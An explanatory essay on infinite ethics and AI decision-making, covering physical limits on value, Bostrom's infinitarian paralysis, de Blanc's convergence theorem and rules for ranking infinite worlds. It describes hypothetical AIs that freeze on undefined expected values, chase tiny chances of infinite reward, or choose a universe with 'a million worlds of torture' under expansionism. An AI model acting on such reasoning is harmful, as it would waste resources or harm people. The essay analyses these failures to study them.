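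They begin with economic growth. If it grew 2% a year, the world economy would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times larger in 100,000 years. But if someone turned the whole mass of the Milky Way into 4 × 10⁴⁰ people, and each produced a million dollars' worth of value a year for all that time, the total would be an annual return of only 0.08% on everything humanity could invest today. Over longer periods, the resources within reach can grow no faster than the volume of a sphere that expands at the speed of light. That volume grows with the cube of time, and any steady percentage growth eventually outpaces it.

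Value might depend on how matter is arranged as well as on how much there is, so Sandberg and Manheim next limit the number of possible arrangements. The Bekenstein bound says that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If someone tried to pack in more, the energy required would turn the region into a black hole. For the Milky Way the limit is 2.5 × 10¹⁰⁶ bits, and for everything reachable it is 8.3 × 10¹²¹. A further law of quantum mechanics limits how fast a system can change, to about 6 × 10³³ steps per second for each joule of energy. Finite energy and finite time therefore allow only finitely many steps.

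A finite number of bits can take only finitely many states, so if an agent ranks those states from worst to best, the best is a finite number of places above the worst. The agent might still consider one good infinitely better than another, meaning that no amount of the second could make up for losing any of the first. Sandberg and Manheim argue that finite numbers can represent even this preference if the supply of goods is limited.

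Suppose there can be at most ten each of goods A, B and C, where one A matters more than all the Bs and Cs together, and one B matters more than all the Cs. Values of 1 for each C, 11 for each B and 121 for each A preserve this ranking, because ten Bs and ten Cs are worth 120 together. The paper's formula would give each A a value of only 101, which is too low, but the argument still holds after an easy correction.

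This works for choices between certain outcomes, but gambles are harder. An agent could turn down a sure dollar for any chance at all of winning some prize, and no finite value for the prize would explain that. Sandberg and Manheim respond that some probabilities are too small to mean anything. Suppose Robert gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to receiving $100 billion. Even evidence that favoured the payment by 10⁵⁰ to 1 would leave him almost certain that it had not happened. They argue that if no evidence the universe could contain would persuade him, the probability should play no part in his decisions. This is the most disputable step, because an agent can care about what happens even if it could never confirm it.

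The result also depends on what an agent values. If value is proportional to the number of good lives, the limit is an ordinary finite number that an AI could estimate. But if the value of a future could double with each extra bit of storage, the maximum would have about 10¹²¹ digits. An AI with that value function would behave much as if the maximum were infinite, since even a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching it would outweigh everything else.

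Like Tarsney and Wilkinson, Sandberg and Manheim set aside the brains that might form after heat death. They make one exception, for an act that destroyed space-time and so prevented any of these brains from forming.

They concede that physics might be wrong in a way that permits infinite value, and that any nonzero probability of this makes expected value infinite. Whether an agent may disregard such a small chance is a separate question. They argue for a low probability because scientific revolutions have usually refined earlier theories instead of discarding them, and because relativity and quantum mechanics both put tighter limits on what can happen than the physics they replaced.

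One part of Sandberg and Manheim's case has weakened since 2021, when they wrote that there was no evidence for or against changing dark energy. There is now some evidence for it. But unlimited expansion would also require matter to last. Many theories predict that protons eventually decay, although no experiment has seen it happen, and black holes should slowly evaporate. Sandberg and Manheim point out that several independent parts of physics would all have to allow unlimited expansion.

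### Computing forever

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way for life to think infinitely many thoughts with a finite supply of energy. Because computation takes less energy at lower temperatures, a civilisation in a cooling universe could hibernate while its surroundings grew colder, wake to think for a while, then hibernate for longer. Suppose it has a million thoughts in each waking period, using one unit of energy in the first, half a unit in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. The total energy used never exceeds two units, but the number of thoughts grows without limit.

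Accelerating expansion rules out endless thought on a finite supply of energy. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued in 2000 that the faint radiation from the cosmic horizon sets a minimum temperature. Once a civilisation has cooled to that temperature, each further million thoughts uses as much energy as the last, so a finite supply runs out. Ord adds that some schemes for endless computation need structures that grow without limit, and that on the standard cosmological model nothing can stay connected across more than a fixed distance.

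If dark energy faded away, the floor would disappear and Dyson's proposal would become possible again in principle. The civilisation would still need matter that lasted forever, and clocks and error correction that kept working at ever lower energies. It would also need a growing memory, because a computer with N bits has only 2ᴺ possible states and must eventually repeat states if it runs forever. Someone who thinks an exact repetition of a good life adds no value would not count endless computation in a fixed memory as infinitely valuable.

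### Creating new universes

According to theories of inflation, a tiny region filled with the right kind of energy could grow into a universe of its own. From outside, it would look like a small black hole. Inside, new space would form and expand without taking any room from ours. The process might need little matter to start, because the negative energy of the new universe's gravity can offset the energy of its expanding space. If inflation inside continued forever, the new universe could contain infinitely many galaxies.

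In 1987 the physicists Edward Farhi and Alan Guth identified a serious obstacle to creating a new universe. Under Einstein's theory and standard assumptions about energy, a bubble big enough to become a universe has to begin in a singularity, a point of infinite density like the one at the start of the Big Bang, and nobody knows how to make one. With Jemal Guven, they suggested in 1990 that quantum mechanics might remove the need for a singularity. A bubble too small to grow could "tunnel" to a larger size, much as a particle can pass through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. But the geometry in their calculation was not an ordinary space-time, so it was unclear whether the method applied. Later work hasn't settled whether such tunnelling can happen, and a firm answer probably requires a theory of quantum gravity.

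Even if an AI created a new universe, it could not see or influence that universe after it separated from ours. The AI could try to make the new universe good only by setting its starting conditions. If it could not control those, the new universe might contain infinite suffering as well as infinitely many good lives.

### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

If a computer took one second for its first step, half a second for its second, a quarter of a second for its third, and so on, it would complete infinitely many steps in two seconds. If each step added a moment of good experience, the computer would create infinite value in that time.

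The quantum speed limit is an obstacle because halving the time for a step doubles the energy required. By the 311th step, the computer would need more energy than the mass of the Milky Way and its surroundings could supply. After about 144 halvings, each step would already be shorter than the Planck time of roughly 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, where physicists expect current theories to fail.

A collapsing universe may offer a way around the energy limit. The physicist Frank Tipler proposed that if the collapse took a particular shape, the available energy would grow without limit and a computer could complete infinitely many steps before the end. The crunch that Luu and colleagues describe would not be enough on its own. The computer would also have to survive unlimited heat and density, in conditions that only a theory of quantum gravity could describe.

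Other proposals use black holes. In the mathematical description of a rotating black hole, a traveller who falls in can receive signals from the whole infinite future of the outside universe in a finite time by their own clock, so they could learn the result of a computation that took forever. But the incoming radiation would reach the traveller with unlimited energy, and physicists expect it to destroy the region where the signals would arrive. The computer outside would also have to run forever, so the proposal faces the same obstacles as Dyson's.

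Faster-than-light travel would remove the limit on how far we can reach, but under relativity it would generally also allow messages to be sent into the past. Sandberg and Manheim consider the resulting puzzles about cause and effect worse for ethics than a finite limit.

### Influence without new physics

Acausal influence requires only a large enough universe and a decision theory in which links between similar agents matter, so it doesn't depend on any of these technologies. The stakes are infinite only if there are also infinitely many similar agents.

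Exact copies would be extremely far away. Sandberg and Manheim estimate that the visible universe has about 10 to the power of 4.3 × 10¹²² possible quantum states. If conditions vary at random from place to place, we would expect to search roughly that many regions before finding an exact duplicate of ours. A finite universe with 1,600 times the volume of the observable part would almost certainly contain none. But two AIs can choose alike without being identical. It may be enough that they reason the same way about the same kind of problem, and such AIs could be much more common than exact copies.

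No observation could confirm that such agents exist in infinite numbers. Ord calculates that even descendants who travelled to the edge of the affectable universe could never see anything more than 79.4 billion light years from Earth. An AI would have to use theories it had tested nearby to infer what lay beyond.

Sandberg and Manheim find it "a bit perverse" to base infinite value on acausal influence. They say most arguments for decision theories that count such influence appeal to the good consequences of following them, so it would be odd to use these theories to undermine the same way of judging consequences. Their objection would not persuade someone who accepts evidential decision theory for other reasons. It also doesn't show that an AI should assign acausal influence a probability of zero.

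### Influence on richer universes

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, suggests in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* that our choices might affect universes with far greater resources than ours, perhaps enough for an infinite amount of computation. A computer in such a universe may be simulating ours, and what we do may affect what happens outside the simulation. Or beings in such a universe may reason about our decisions without simulating us in detail, and act on their conclusions. In either case, the most valuable use of the galaxies an AI controls might be to work out whether such universes exist and how we could improve them.

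Dai has in mind universes whose physics permits far more computation than ours. Nick Bostrom's simulation argument instead concerns future humans who simulate their ancestors, presumably in a universe much like ours. Dai takes the richer universes seriously mainly because of the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists as a physical reality. If it's true, some of these structures are rich universes that contain simulations of ours. But Sandberg and Manheim cite the objection that Tegmark's other universes are unreachable and that no observation could prove the hypothesis false.

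More powerful agents could exist even if Tegmark's hypothesis is false. Bostrom's *AI creation and the cosmic host* also considers a deity and the superintelligences that our own civilisation might create. We would influence those superintelligences through ordinary cause and effect.

Dai mainly worries that an AI could easily get this wrong. It might never think of the possibility, miscalculate the expected value of acting on it, or fail to work out how to value the strange beings another universe might contain. Experiments could not reveal the error, because the questions are mostly philosophical. Dai concludes that a single mistake could waste more value than our universe could hold.

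An obvious objection is that the proposal is a form of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises an absurdly large reward in return. Dai is unsure whether the objection succeeds. But he recommends first reaching a position from which we could work out the right answer, rather than acting now on a tiny chance of a huge reward. That is a much smaller commitment, although an AI that kept devoting resources to the question without ever answering it could still lose a great deal.

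### What evidence could bear on each possibility

| Possibility | What would have to be true | What evidence could bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Space is infinite, but an AI can affect only part of it | Space is flat or negatively curved and doesn't join up with itself, or inflation never ends | A clear positive curvature or repeated patterns in the microwave background would count against it; no measurement could confirm it |
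| An AI can reach ever more galaxies | Dark energy fades until w stays at or above −1/3, space is infinite, and matter lasts | DESI and Euclid results from 2027 on; searches for proton decay |
| The universe collapses within tens of billions of years | The density of dark energy becomes negative enough to reverse the expansion | Better measurements of w; a tested theory of what dark energy is |
| Computation continues forever | The expansion stops accelerating, and memory, clocks and error correction work at ever lower energies | The same dark energy data; research on the energy costs of computing |
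| An AI creates new universes | Quantum gravity lets a small bubble grow into a universe, and someone can build the bubble | A tested theory of quantum gravity; evidence for inflation |
| A computer finishes infinitely many steps | The quantum speed limit fails, or energy grows without limit in a collapse | Tests of quantum mechanics at high energies; a theory of quantum gravity |
| Acausal influence involves infinite value | Infinitely many agents decide as the AI does, and the right decision theory counts them | Indirect evidence about the size of the universe; philosophical argument about decision theory |
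| Choices here bear on richer universes | Such universes exist, and events in them depend on what we do | Almost none from observation, unless signs of a simulation appeared; mainly philosophical argument |

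## Paralysis when no act changes an infinite total

Infinitarian paralysis could affect an AI even without new physics, because the AI might change only a finite part of a universe whose total value is already infinite or undefined.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom argues from four premises:

1. The universe may be canonically infinite, with infinitely many good parts and infinitely many bad ones.
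2. The value of a universe is the sum of the values of its parts.
3. An agent can add or remove only a finite amount of value.
4. Adding a finite amount to an infinite quantity, or subtracting it, leaves the quantity unchanged.

If the right act is the one that leads to the greatest total, then no act is better than any other. Preventing a genocide would be no better than committing one. Bostrom thinks we should reject any moral view that has this result.

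The problem arises because the total is infinite, not just because it is large. If a hundred thousand other planets have had genocides of their own, a genocide on Earth is a tiny fraction of all the suffering in the universe, but it still adds millions of destroyed lives to the total. If the total is already infinite, the same genocide doesn't change it.

Any probability above zero that the universe is infinite is enough to paralyse an agent that maximises expected value. Bostrom thinks current cosmology makes an infinite universe quite likely.

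Changing what counts as valuable does not help either, because an infinite universe would presumably contain infinitely many examples of anything an agent might plausibly care about, whether pleasures, acts of courage or democracies. To avoid paralysis, an agent has to change which parts of the universe it counts, how it adds up their value, or how it uses the result to choose.

### Which moral views are affected

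The argument applies to any view that adds up value across the universe and judges acts by the result. Classical utilitarianism is the clearest example. Average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the average welfare of everyone in them, has the same problem because a finite change to an infinite population leaves the average unchanged. Most views that give extra weight to the worst off also have this problem.

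Many people hold a mixed view, on which we should do good but also keep promises and refrain from killing. Bostrom points out that if no act can change an infinite total, the part about doing good would no longer guide our choices, while the duties would remain. An AI with a mixed view might then be honest and harmless, yet have no reason to prefer 20 billion flourishing galaxies to 20 billion empty ones.

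### The same sum in a machine

Suppose an AI can cultivate its galaxy, which is worth 100, or abandon it, which is worth 0. It gives a probability of 0.001 to a universe with infinite good and only finite bad. If it maximises expected total value, its calculation is:

Cultivate: 0.001 × ∞ + 0.999 × 100 = ∞

Abandon: 0.001 × ∞ + 0.999 × 0 = ∞

Without the infinite term, cultivating would win by 99.9. With it, the plans tie.

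The problem is worse in a canonically infinite universe, where the infinite term becomes 0.001 × (∞ − ∞), which is undefined. Adding 99.9 leaves the total undefined, so the AI has no scores to compare.

What the AI does next depends on programming details that perhaps nobody thought of as moral choices. Standard computer arithmetic has a symbol for infinity and a special result, "not a number", for ∞ − ∞. A test of whether ∞ is greater than ∞ returns "false", and so does any greater-than test with "not a number" on either side.

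Many programs find the best option by provisionally choosing the first one and replacing it only when a later one scores higher. If the scores are all infinite or undefined, no later option scores higher, so the AI carries out whichever plan came first on its list. Another program might start with no plan and accept one only if it beats the best score so far. Undefined scores would then leave the AI with no plan, and it would do nothing while distant galaxies moved out of reach. A program that broke ties at random would cultivate the galaxy half the time. If it had a thousand plans and only one was good, it would have a one in a thousand chance of picking that one.

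### When every outcome is finite

An AI could have the same trouble even if it were certain that the universe was finite. *Exceeding Expectations*, by Christian Tarsney, discusses the Pasadena game, in which a player flips a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on flip n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …

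In this order the sum is about 0.69. If we take two gains for every loss, the same terms add up to about 1.04, and other orders can produce any number. Raising every payoff by 1 improves the game, but an agent that compares expected values can't detect the improvement, because both are undefined.

The size of the universe can cause a similar problem. Assuming the universe is finite, Tarsney sets the probability that its volume is more than k times the minimum at k to the power of −2/3. The chance that it is more than a thousand times the minimum is therefore 1 in 100. Each further thousandfold increase in size reduces the probability only a hundredfold, so the expected size is infinite even though every possible size is finite. If the average galaxy might be good or bad overall, the expected total value is undefined.

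### De Blanc's theorem

That result depends on one particular prior. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved a much more general result about idealised agents that consider every environment a computer program could generate. The theorem has four main assumptions:

- At each step the agent acts and receives a perception, and its utility depends only on the endless sequence of perceptions.
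- The agent gives a probability above zero to every computable environment, meaning every environment whose responses a program could calculate.
- A program can take the description of any such environment and calculate a positive number that the agent's probability for it never falls below.
- Utility is "computably unbounded from above". A program can examine the beginning of some perception sequences and certify that their utility is at least a certain number, and there is no limit to the numbers it can certify. This must hold among the sequences that match what the agent has already perceived.

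Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, every policy's expected utility is undefined. Experience doesn't help, because the theorem applies after any finite number of observations.

The proof uses a sequence of numbers that grows too fast for any program to compute an upper bound on it. Given a list of all the programs that might output a number, let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs before stopping. Suppose some computable function stayed above B from some point on. A program could then work out its own place on the list, calculate the function there and output something larger, which is a contradiction. So B exceeds every computable function at infinitely many values of n.

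De Blanc then builds an environment from each program that outputs a number. The environment first reproduces everything the agent has perceived so far. It then runs the program to get its number, N, searches for perceptions with a certified utility of at least N, and feeds them to the agent regardless of what the agent does. The agent's evidence can't count against such an environment, since the environment predicted all of it.

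By the third assumption, the probabilities of these environments shrink no faster than some computable rate. Their utilities grow as fast as B, so infinitely many of them have a utility of at least 1 divided by their probability. For each of those, probability times utility is at least 1, so the products can't add up to a finite number.

An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007), describes a simpler version in which the agent feeds one number into an unknown function and values the output. In this version, a computable utility function has convergent expected values if and only if it is bounded.

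The easiest assumption to question is that the agent cares only about its perceptions, which de Blanc compares to assuming that people care only about their perceptions of their families. The theorem would not apply to an AI that valued real galaxies, though its expected values might still fail to converge. An agent could also avoid the theorem by considering fewer environments or having a utility function that no program can calculate, but de Blanc suggests that the simplest remedy may be a bounded utility function.

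AIXI, the best-known design for such an idealised agent, already has a bound. It adds up future rewards using weights that have a finite total, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. If no reward exceeds 1 and the weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the sum can never exceed 1. They also extend AIXI to any continuous utility function, roughly one for which sufficiently late events make very little difference, and prove that a best policy exists. This doesn't conflict with de Blanc's theorem, because a continuous utility function over endless histories is always bounded when the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step.

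### Counting the difference an act makes

Another possible remedy, besides a bound on value, is to have an agent maximise the welfare it adds rather than the total. Joe Carlsmith prefers this approach in *On infinite ethics*: "Size of drop, not size of bucket." If infinitely many people have a welfare of 1 and an act raises ten of them to 2, the act adds 10, although the total is infinite either way.

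An AI that totals the universe's value under each plan and then subtracts gets ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. If it instead works out what each plan changes before adding anything up, it gets 100 for cultivating the galaxy and 0 for abandoning it.

Bostrom objects that the agent would have to do good while knowing that this did not make the universe as a whole better. In his example, an endless line of people alternates between a welfare of 1 and −1, and an agent can raise one person from 1 to 2. Total welfare is undefined both before and after. This is awkward for someone who became a utilitarian to make the world better, but it is far easier to accept than indifference to genocide.

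His other, more serious objection is that the AI can't be certain its effects are finite, since relativity or current cosmology might be wrong. If it assigns even a one in a billion chance to a plan helping infinitely many people and harming infinitely many others, the expected difference the plan makes includes 10⁻⁹ × (∞ − ∞), so it is undefined.

Designers could tell the AI to count only effects that travel no faster than light. But if the AI later found good evidence that it could influence events faster than light, it would be wrong to ignore the people affected. Even the region that light can reach might contain infinitely many people, for example if the universe goes through endless cycles. Counting differences therefore solves the problem only for an AI that is certain its effects are finite.

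### Comparing worlds place by place

Tarsney and Wilkinson turn the idea of counting differences into a precise principle, which they call Sum of Differences. The agent subtracts one world from the other at each location and then adds up the results:

| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | All later ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plan B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
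| A minus B | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both worlds have an infinite total, but the differences add up to 1, so plan A is better. The principle applies only when the differences add up to the same sum in any order.

To compare two plans under uncertainty, the AI takes each amount of value that might occur at each location, multiplies it by the difference in that amount's probability between the plans, and adds up the results. Locations with the same probabilities under both plans add nothing to the sum, even if the choice changes what actually happens there. If the AI's predictable effects are finite, it can ignore the rest of the universe.

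Average utilitarianism needs separate treatment because the value of adding a person depends on how well off everyone else is. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that the problem becomes simpler when the unaffected population is large. Suppose an AI can raise ten billion people from a welfare of 1 to 2, or leave them at 1 and add 100 billion people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, the averages are 2 and about 1.45, so raising welfare is better. If there are also 10¹⁵ other people with an average welfare of 0, the averages are about 0.00002 and 0.00016, so adding people is better.

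As the unaffected population grows, both averages approach 0, but adding people still gives the higher one. An agent could therefore use the ranking that holds for every sufficiently large population, and Tarsney and Thomas suggest that their results can help extend such views to infinite populations. But the ranking depends on the unaffected people's average welfare. If it were 1.6 instead of 0, adding people at 1.5 would make things worse. An AI could not observe most of these people, and in an infinite population the average can depend on the order in which people are counted.

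Place-by-place comparison also requires the probabilities at unaffected locations to match exactly. Bostrom thinks it would be almost miraculous if they always did for far-fetched infinite scenarios, whose probabilities rest on analogies, hunches and judgements of simplicity. In a computer, rounding errors alone might produce a difference of 10⁻¹⁹ at each of infinitely many locations, which would add up to an infinite total. Programmers could tell the AI to treat such differences as zero, but it would then also ignore small real effects on infinitely many people.

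Predictable infinite effects cause no trouble if they are all gains or all losses. Some other cases need only a small repair. Suppose each of infinitely many possible people has a 10% chance of existing. Under plan A, each has a 5% chance of a life worth 1 and a 5% chance of a life worth 2. Plan B changes these chances to 4.9% and 5.1%. Plan B is clearly better, but the sum of the differences between the plans contains infinitely many gains of 0.002 and infinitely many losses of 0.001, so it has no fixed value. Tarsney and Wilkinson measure each life from a baseline of 1 instead of 0. The losses then disappear and the gains add up to infinity.

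No such repair works when the AI raises from 50% to 51% the chance of an infinite population with infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones. The same is true when two plans would create different infinite populations, each with good and bad lives, or when a plan makes it more likely that welfare in an infinite society will alternate between 2 and 6 instead of between 3 and 4, with a higher average but more inequality. Tarsney and Wilkinson see no clear answer in any of these cases and accept that the options may be incomparable. More complete rules for ranking infinite worlds can settle some of them, but they have drawbacks.

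Tarsney and Wilkinson note that such cases may arise mainly in choices that affect humanity's long-term survival or future values. What someone eats for breakfast probably has no predictable effect on whether infinite populations ever exist. But an AI in control of a galaxy would often make choices that could have such an effect, so their method would protect its minor choices better than its most important ones.

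### Choosing by stochastic dominance

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney proposes doing without expected values. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. He argues that an agent may choose any option that no other option dominates.

Suppose an AI gives a 45% chance to infinite good, a 45% chance to infinite bad, and a 10% chance to a finite universe worth 11 if it cultivates the galaxy and 10 if it doesn't. The expected value of each act is undefined. But cultivating gives a 55% chance of a universe worth at least 11, compared with 45% for not cultivating, and for every other value it is at least as likely to produce a universe worth that much or more. Cultivating therefore dominates. Comparing acts this way still works if the AI thinks the universe is probably canonically infinite, as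 long as it treats ∞ − ∞ as a separate value that is neither better nor worse than any other.

This approach gives an answer only because the universe might be finite. Bostrom discusses a related rule, under which an agent first looks for the best balance between the chances of infinite good and infinite bad, then breaks ties by considering only finite universes. He finds it odd that the wrongness of genocide should depend on some remaining chance that the universe is finite. An AI would be paralysed again if it became certain that the universe was canonically infinite and gave every such universe the same value.

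Dominance also seems too weak for ordinary decisions. It doesn't settle the choice between 100 units for certain and a gamble with a 30% chance of 500 and a 70% chance of 10, because the certain option is more likely to reach 100 and the gamble is more likely to reach 500. Tarsney answers that uncertainty about the rest of the universe can make one option dominate.

He imagines Methuselah, the only being in the universe, choosing between 100 happy years for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500. Neither option dominates. Now suppose a box will also add or subtract a random number of years, drawn from a distribution centred on zero with very wide tails. Half the draws fall within 10,000 years of zero. Methuselah's chance of ending up with at least 100 happy years is 50% if he takes the certain option and about 50.2% if he gambles. The gamble also gives him a better chance of reaching every other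 total, so it now dominates.

The box's distribution has no defined average, so an agent that maximised expected value could not choose. An AI that knew the universe was finite, but not how much value it contained, could be in a similar position, but it could often use dominance to choose.

Dominance requires taking long shots less readily than maximizing expected value does. Tarsney assumes a much narrower spread of uncertainty and considers an option with a 50% chance of losing one life and some smaller chance of saving two. Its expected value is positive once the chance of saving them exceeds 25%, but it dominates doing nothing only once that chance reaches about 25.2%. If the option could save 2,000 lives instead, those thresholds are 0.025% and about 0.3%.

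This leaves some choices open. If we ignore uncertainty about the rest of the universe, dominance permits an AI to take either 10 units for certain or a gamble with a 99% chance of 9 units and a 1% chance of infinite value. The AI would have to choose on some other basis, which could be as arbitrary as the order in which the options are listed. Tarsney also says that applying his main results to infinite worlds requires a satisfactory way of ranking them, which nobody yet has.

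### Whether a real AI would be paralysed

No experiment has tested this, and current AI systems don't work like the machine in these examples. As Wyeth and Hutter note, developers train the most advanced systems mainly to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), although reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, is also important. A language model doesn't choose each word by adding up value across possible universes. If it wrote out such a sum while planning and got an undefined result, it would still produce some answer.

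A model could, however, reason through Bostrom's argument in words and act on the conclusion. Philosophers have discussed the argument for more than twenty years, and nearly all treat paralysis as a reason to reject one of the premises. Tarsney and Wilkinson mention one exception, Smith, who in 2003 used similar premises to argue for what amounts to moral nihilism. A model that had learned from this literature would probably side with the majority.

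The danger is greater if an AI or its developers build a separate planning system that maximises expected total value, or if an AI tries to make its values consistent and settles on a simple sum over the whole universe. What happens to a galaxy could then depend on how the AI's software handles ties and undefined numbers.

Developers would quickly notice an AI that couldn't choose between two ways of fixing a program, but they might not notice one that was indifferent only when its choices might have infinite effects, because ordinary training tasks don't include deciding what to do with galaxies. Faced with that decision, the AI might keep following old instructions or habits rather than freeze. Most of the galaxies' potential value could then be lost because the AI had no reason to look for a better use for them.

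## Rules for ranking infinite worlds and the errors each could cause

Adding up the differences between two plans works well until an AI's choices have infinitely many predictable effects, some good and some bad. The AI then needs a more decisive rule for ranking infinite worlds. Philosophers and economists have proposed several such rules, but an AI that strictly applied any of them could waste resources.

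### Pareto against neutrality

Two very plausible principles contradict each other in infinite worlds. Under the Pareto principle, if two worlds contain the same people and one world is better for some of them and worse for none, that world is better. Under neutrality, it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare, so two worlds are equally good if we can pair everyone in one with an equally well-off person in the other, with nobody left over.

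*On infinite ethics* illustrates the conflict with two worlds that contain the same people:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fourth person well off | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | … |
| Every second person well off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |

The lower world is better by Pareto, because persons 3, 7, 11 and so on gain and nobody loses. But we can pair persons 1, 5, 9 and so on in the upper world with persons 1, 3, 5 and so on in the lower one. We can pair the badly off in the same way, so the worlds are equally good by neutrality. This conflict can't arise in a finite world, where helping someone always changes how many people are well off.

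Carlsmith's impression is that most philosophers in this debate give up neutrality. Keeping it would mean that helping infinitely many people without making anyone worse off might not make the world better, and that adding infinitely many suffering people to a world that already had infinitely many would not make it worse. Carlsmith still finds neutrality hard to abandon, because the worlds with and without these changes look identical once we stop tracking who is who.

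### Why some worlds stay unranked

A weaker principle is compatible with Pareto. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, require only that the ranking of two worlds stays the same if we reshuffle welfare among people in the same way in both. But no complete ranking satisfies both this principle and Pareto.

Suppose only the odd-numbered people are well off in world A, and only the even-numbered people in world B. Swapping each odd-numbered person's welfare with that of the next person turns A into B and B into A. If A were better than B and the swap preserved the ranking, B would also have to be better than A. This is a contradiction, so neither world can be better.

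A and B can't be equally good either. Let A-minus be the same as A except that person 1 is badly off. A is better than A-minus by Pareto, so if A and B were equally good, B would also be better than A-minus. But swapping person 2 with person 3, person 4 with person 5 and so on turns B and A-minus into each other, which produces the same contradiction. A and B are therefore incomparable.

An AI could lose resources because of such gaps. Suppose it is about to create A-minus and gives up one galaxy to create the better world A instead. It then trades A for B, since neither is better, and B for A-minus for the same reason. It is back where it started, with one galaxy fewer. The AI could avoid this by remembering its earlier options and refusing the last trade, but it would then treat B as better than A-minus only because of the order in which the offers came.

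Goodman and Lederman also prove a limit on how many worlds a rule can rank. They add the condition that if one world is at least as good as another, it must remain so after both are blended with the same third world. Blending gives each person a weighted average of their welfare in the original world and in the third. For worlds with finitely many welfare levels, the most decisive rule that meets all these conditions adds up the differences in welfare person by person, as Tarsney and Wilkinson's Sum of Differences does. Any rule that ranks more worlds must break one of the conditions, and the blending condition is the easiest to question because it excludes some views on which equality matters.

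Complete rankings exist if we keep Pareto and require neutrality only when finitely many people trade places. But mathematicians have proved that nobody can describe such a ranking explicitly, so no programmer could give one to an AI.

### People, times and places

The Pareto principle gives different answers depending on what counts as a location. Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite Utility*, imagines a world in which a new person arrives in each period and lives for two periods. Person 1 has welfare of −2 and then 4, person 2 has −8 and then 16, and person 3 has −32 and then 64. Every life is good overall, with totals of 2, 8 and 32. But the total in each period is negative, at −2, −4, −16 and so on. An AI that applied Pareto to periods would rather create a world where everyone's welfare was always zero.

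Applying Pareto to individual people has a different drawback, because large decisions change who will exist. Jonsson compares conserving a natural resource, which gives successive generations a welfare of 2, 2, 2, 2 and so on, with depleting it, which gives 3, 3, 1, 1 and so on. If entirely different people would exist under each policy, Pareto applied to individuals can't compare the policies.

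Jonsson solves this by comparing whoever arrives at a given time under one policy with whoever arrives at that time under the other. Conservation then ranks higher, because it is better by 1 for every generation after the second. The paper works with a simple case in which one person arrives at each of a fixed series of times. An AI deciding how many people would ever live would need a more general version.

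### Totals in expanding regions

The most popular way to rank more worlds uses the positions of people and events in space and time. Suppose we draw a sphere around some point, add up the value inside it in each world, and let the sphere grow. If one world's total eventually becomes and stays higher, whichever point we start from, that world is better. The philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed a rule of this kind in 1997, and the approach is now called expansionism.

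Bostrom imagines an immortal who has always existed and always will. In the first world, the value of their days alternates between 3 and 2, and in the second, between 4 and 0. Subtracting the second world's values from the first's gives daily differences of −1 and +2, repeated forever, so Sum of Differences gives no answer. But any stretch of at least four days contains more value in the first world, so expansionism ranks it higher, as most people would.

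Vallentyne and Kagan's rule ranks worlds without measuring how much better one is than another. Suppose an AI could either give everyone in an infinite population a welfare of 2 for certain, or take a 60% chance of giving everyone 3 and a 40% chance of giving everyone 0. Knowing that 3 is better than 2 and 2 is better than 0 doesn't settle the choice. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius proposed calculating the expected value at each location first and then applying the rule. The gamble has an expected value of 1.8 at each location, so the AI should choose the certain 2. According to Wilkinson's *Infinite aggregation and risk* (2020), Bostrom and Meacham separately proposed the same method, which was the only one available at the time.

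Arntzenius's method also handles unpredictable side effects. Suppose that saving a life also adds or removes one unit of value at random at each of infinitely many future times. The running total of these changes will almost certainly keep crossing zero forever, so the rule can't rank the actual outcomes. But the expected change at each time is zero, so only the saved life affects the AI's decision.

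The rule would therefore rank options sensibly for an AI that could affect only finitely many locations, because once the sphere contained everything the AI could change, the two totals would differ by exactly the value the AI had added.

An AI with infinite influence could accept a huge harm just to move happy planets closer together. Imagine an endless line of these planets, spaced one unit apart. A region extending a distance r in both directions contains about 2r planets. Reducing the spacing to 0.9 raises the count to 2r/0.9, or about 2.22r, a gain of about 0.22r planets. If the change also caused harm equal to the value of a million happy planets, the region would still contain more total value than before once r passed 4.5 million. A harm a thousand times worse would only raise that threshold to 4.5 billion, so no finite harm could outweigh the gain. Yet the change would not improve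 the life of anyone on these planets, and *On infinite ethics* points out that nobody there would notice it.

This trade requires infinite influence. If the AI moved only a million planets, a large enough sphere would contain all of them before and after the move, and the gain would vanish. To compress the whole line, the AI would also have to move the billionth planet 100 million units and later planets even further, so an AI with a limited top speed would never finish. The AI is more likely to make this error when designing a new universe. If it could create either a universe with planets 1 unit apart or one with planets 0.9 units apart plus a million worlds of torture, it would choose the one with the torture.

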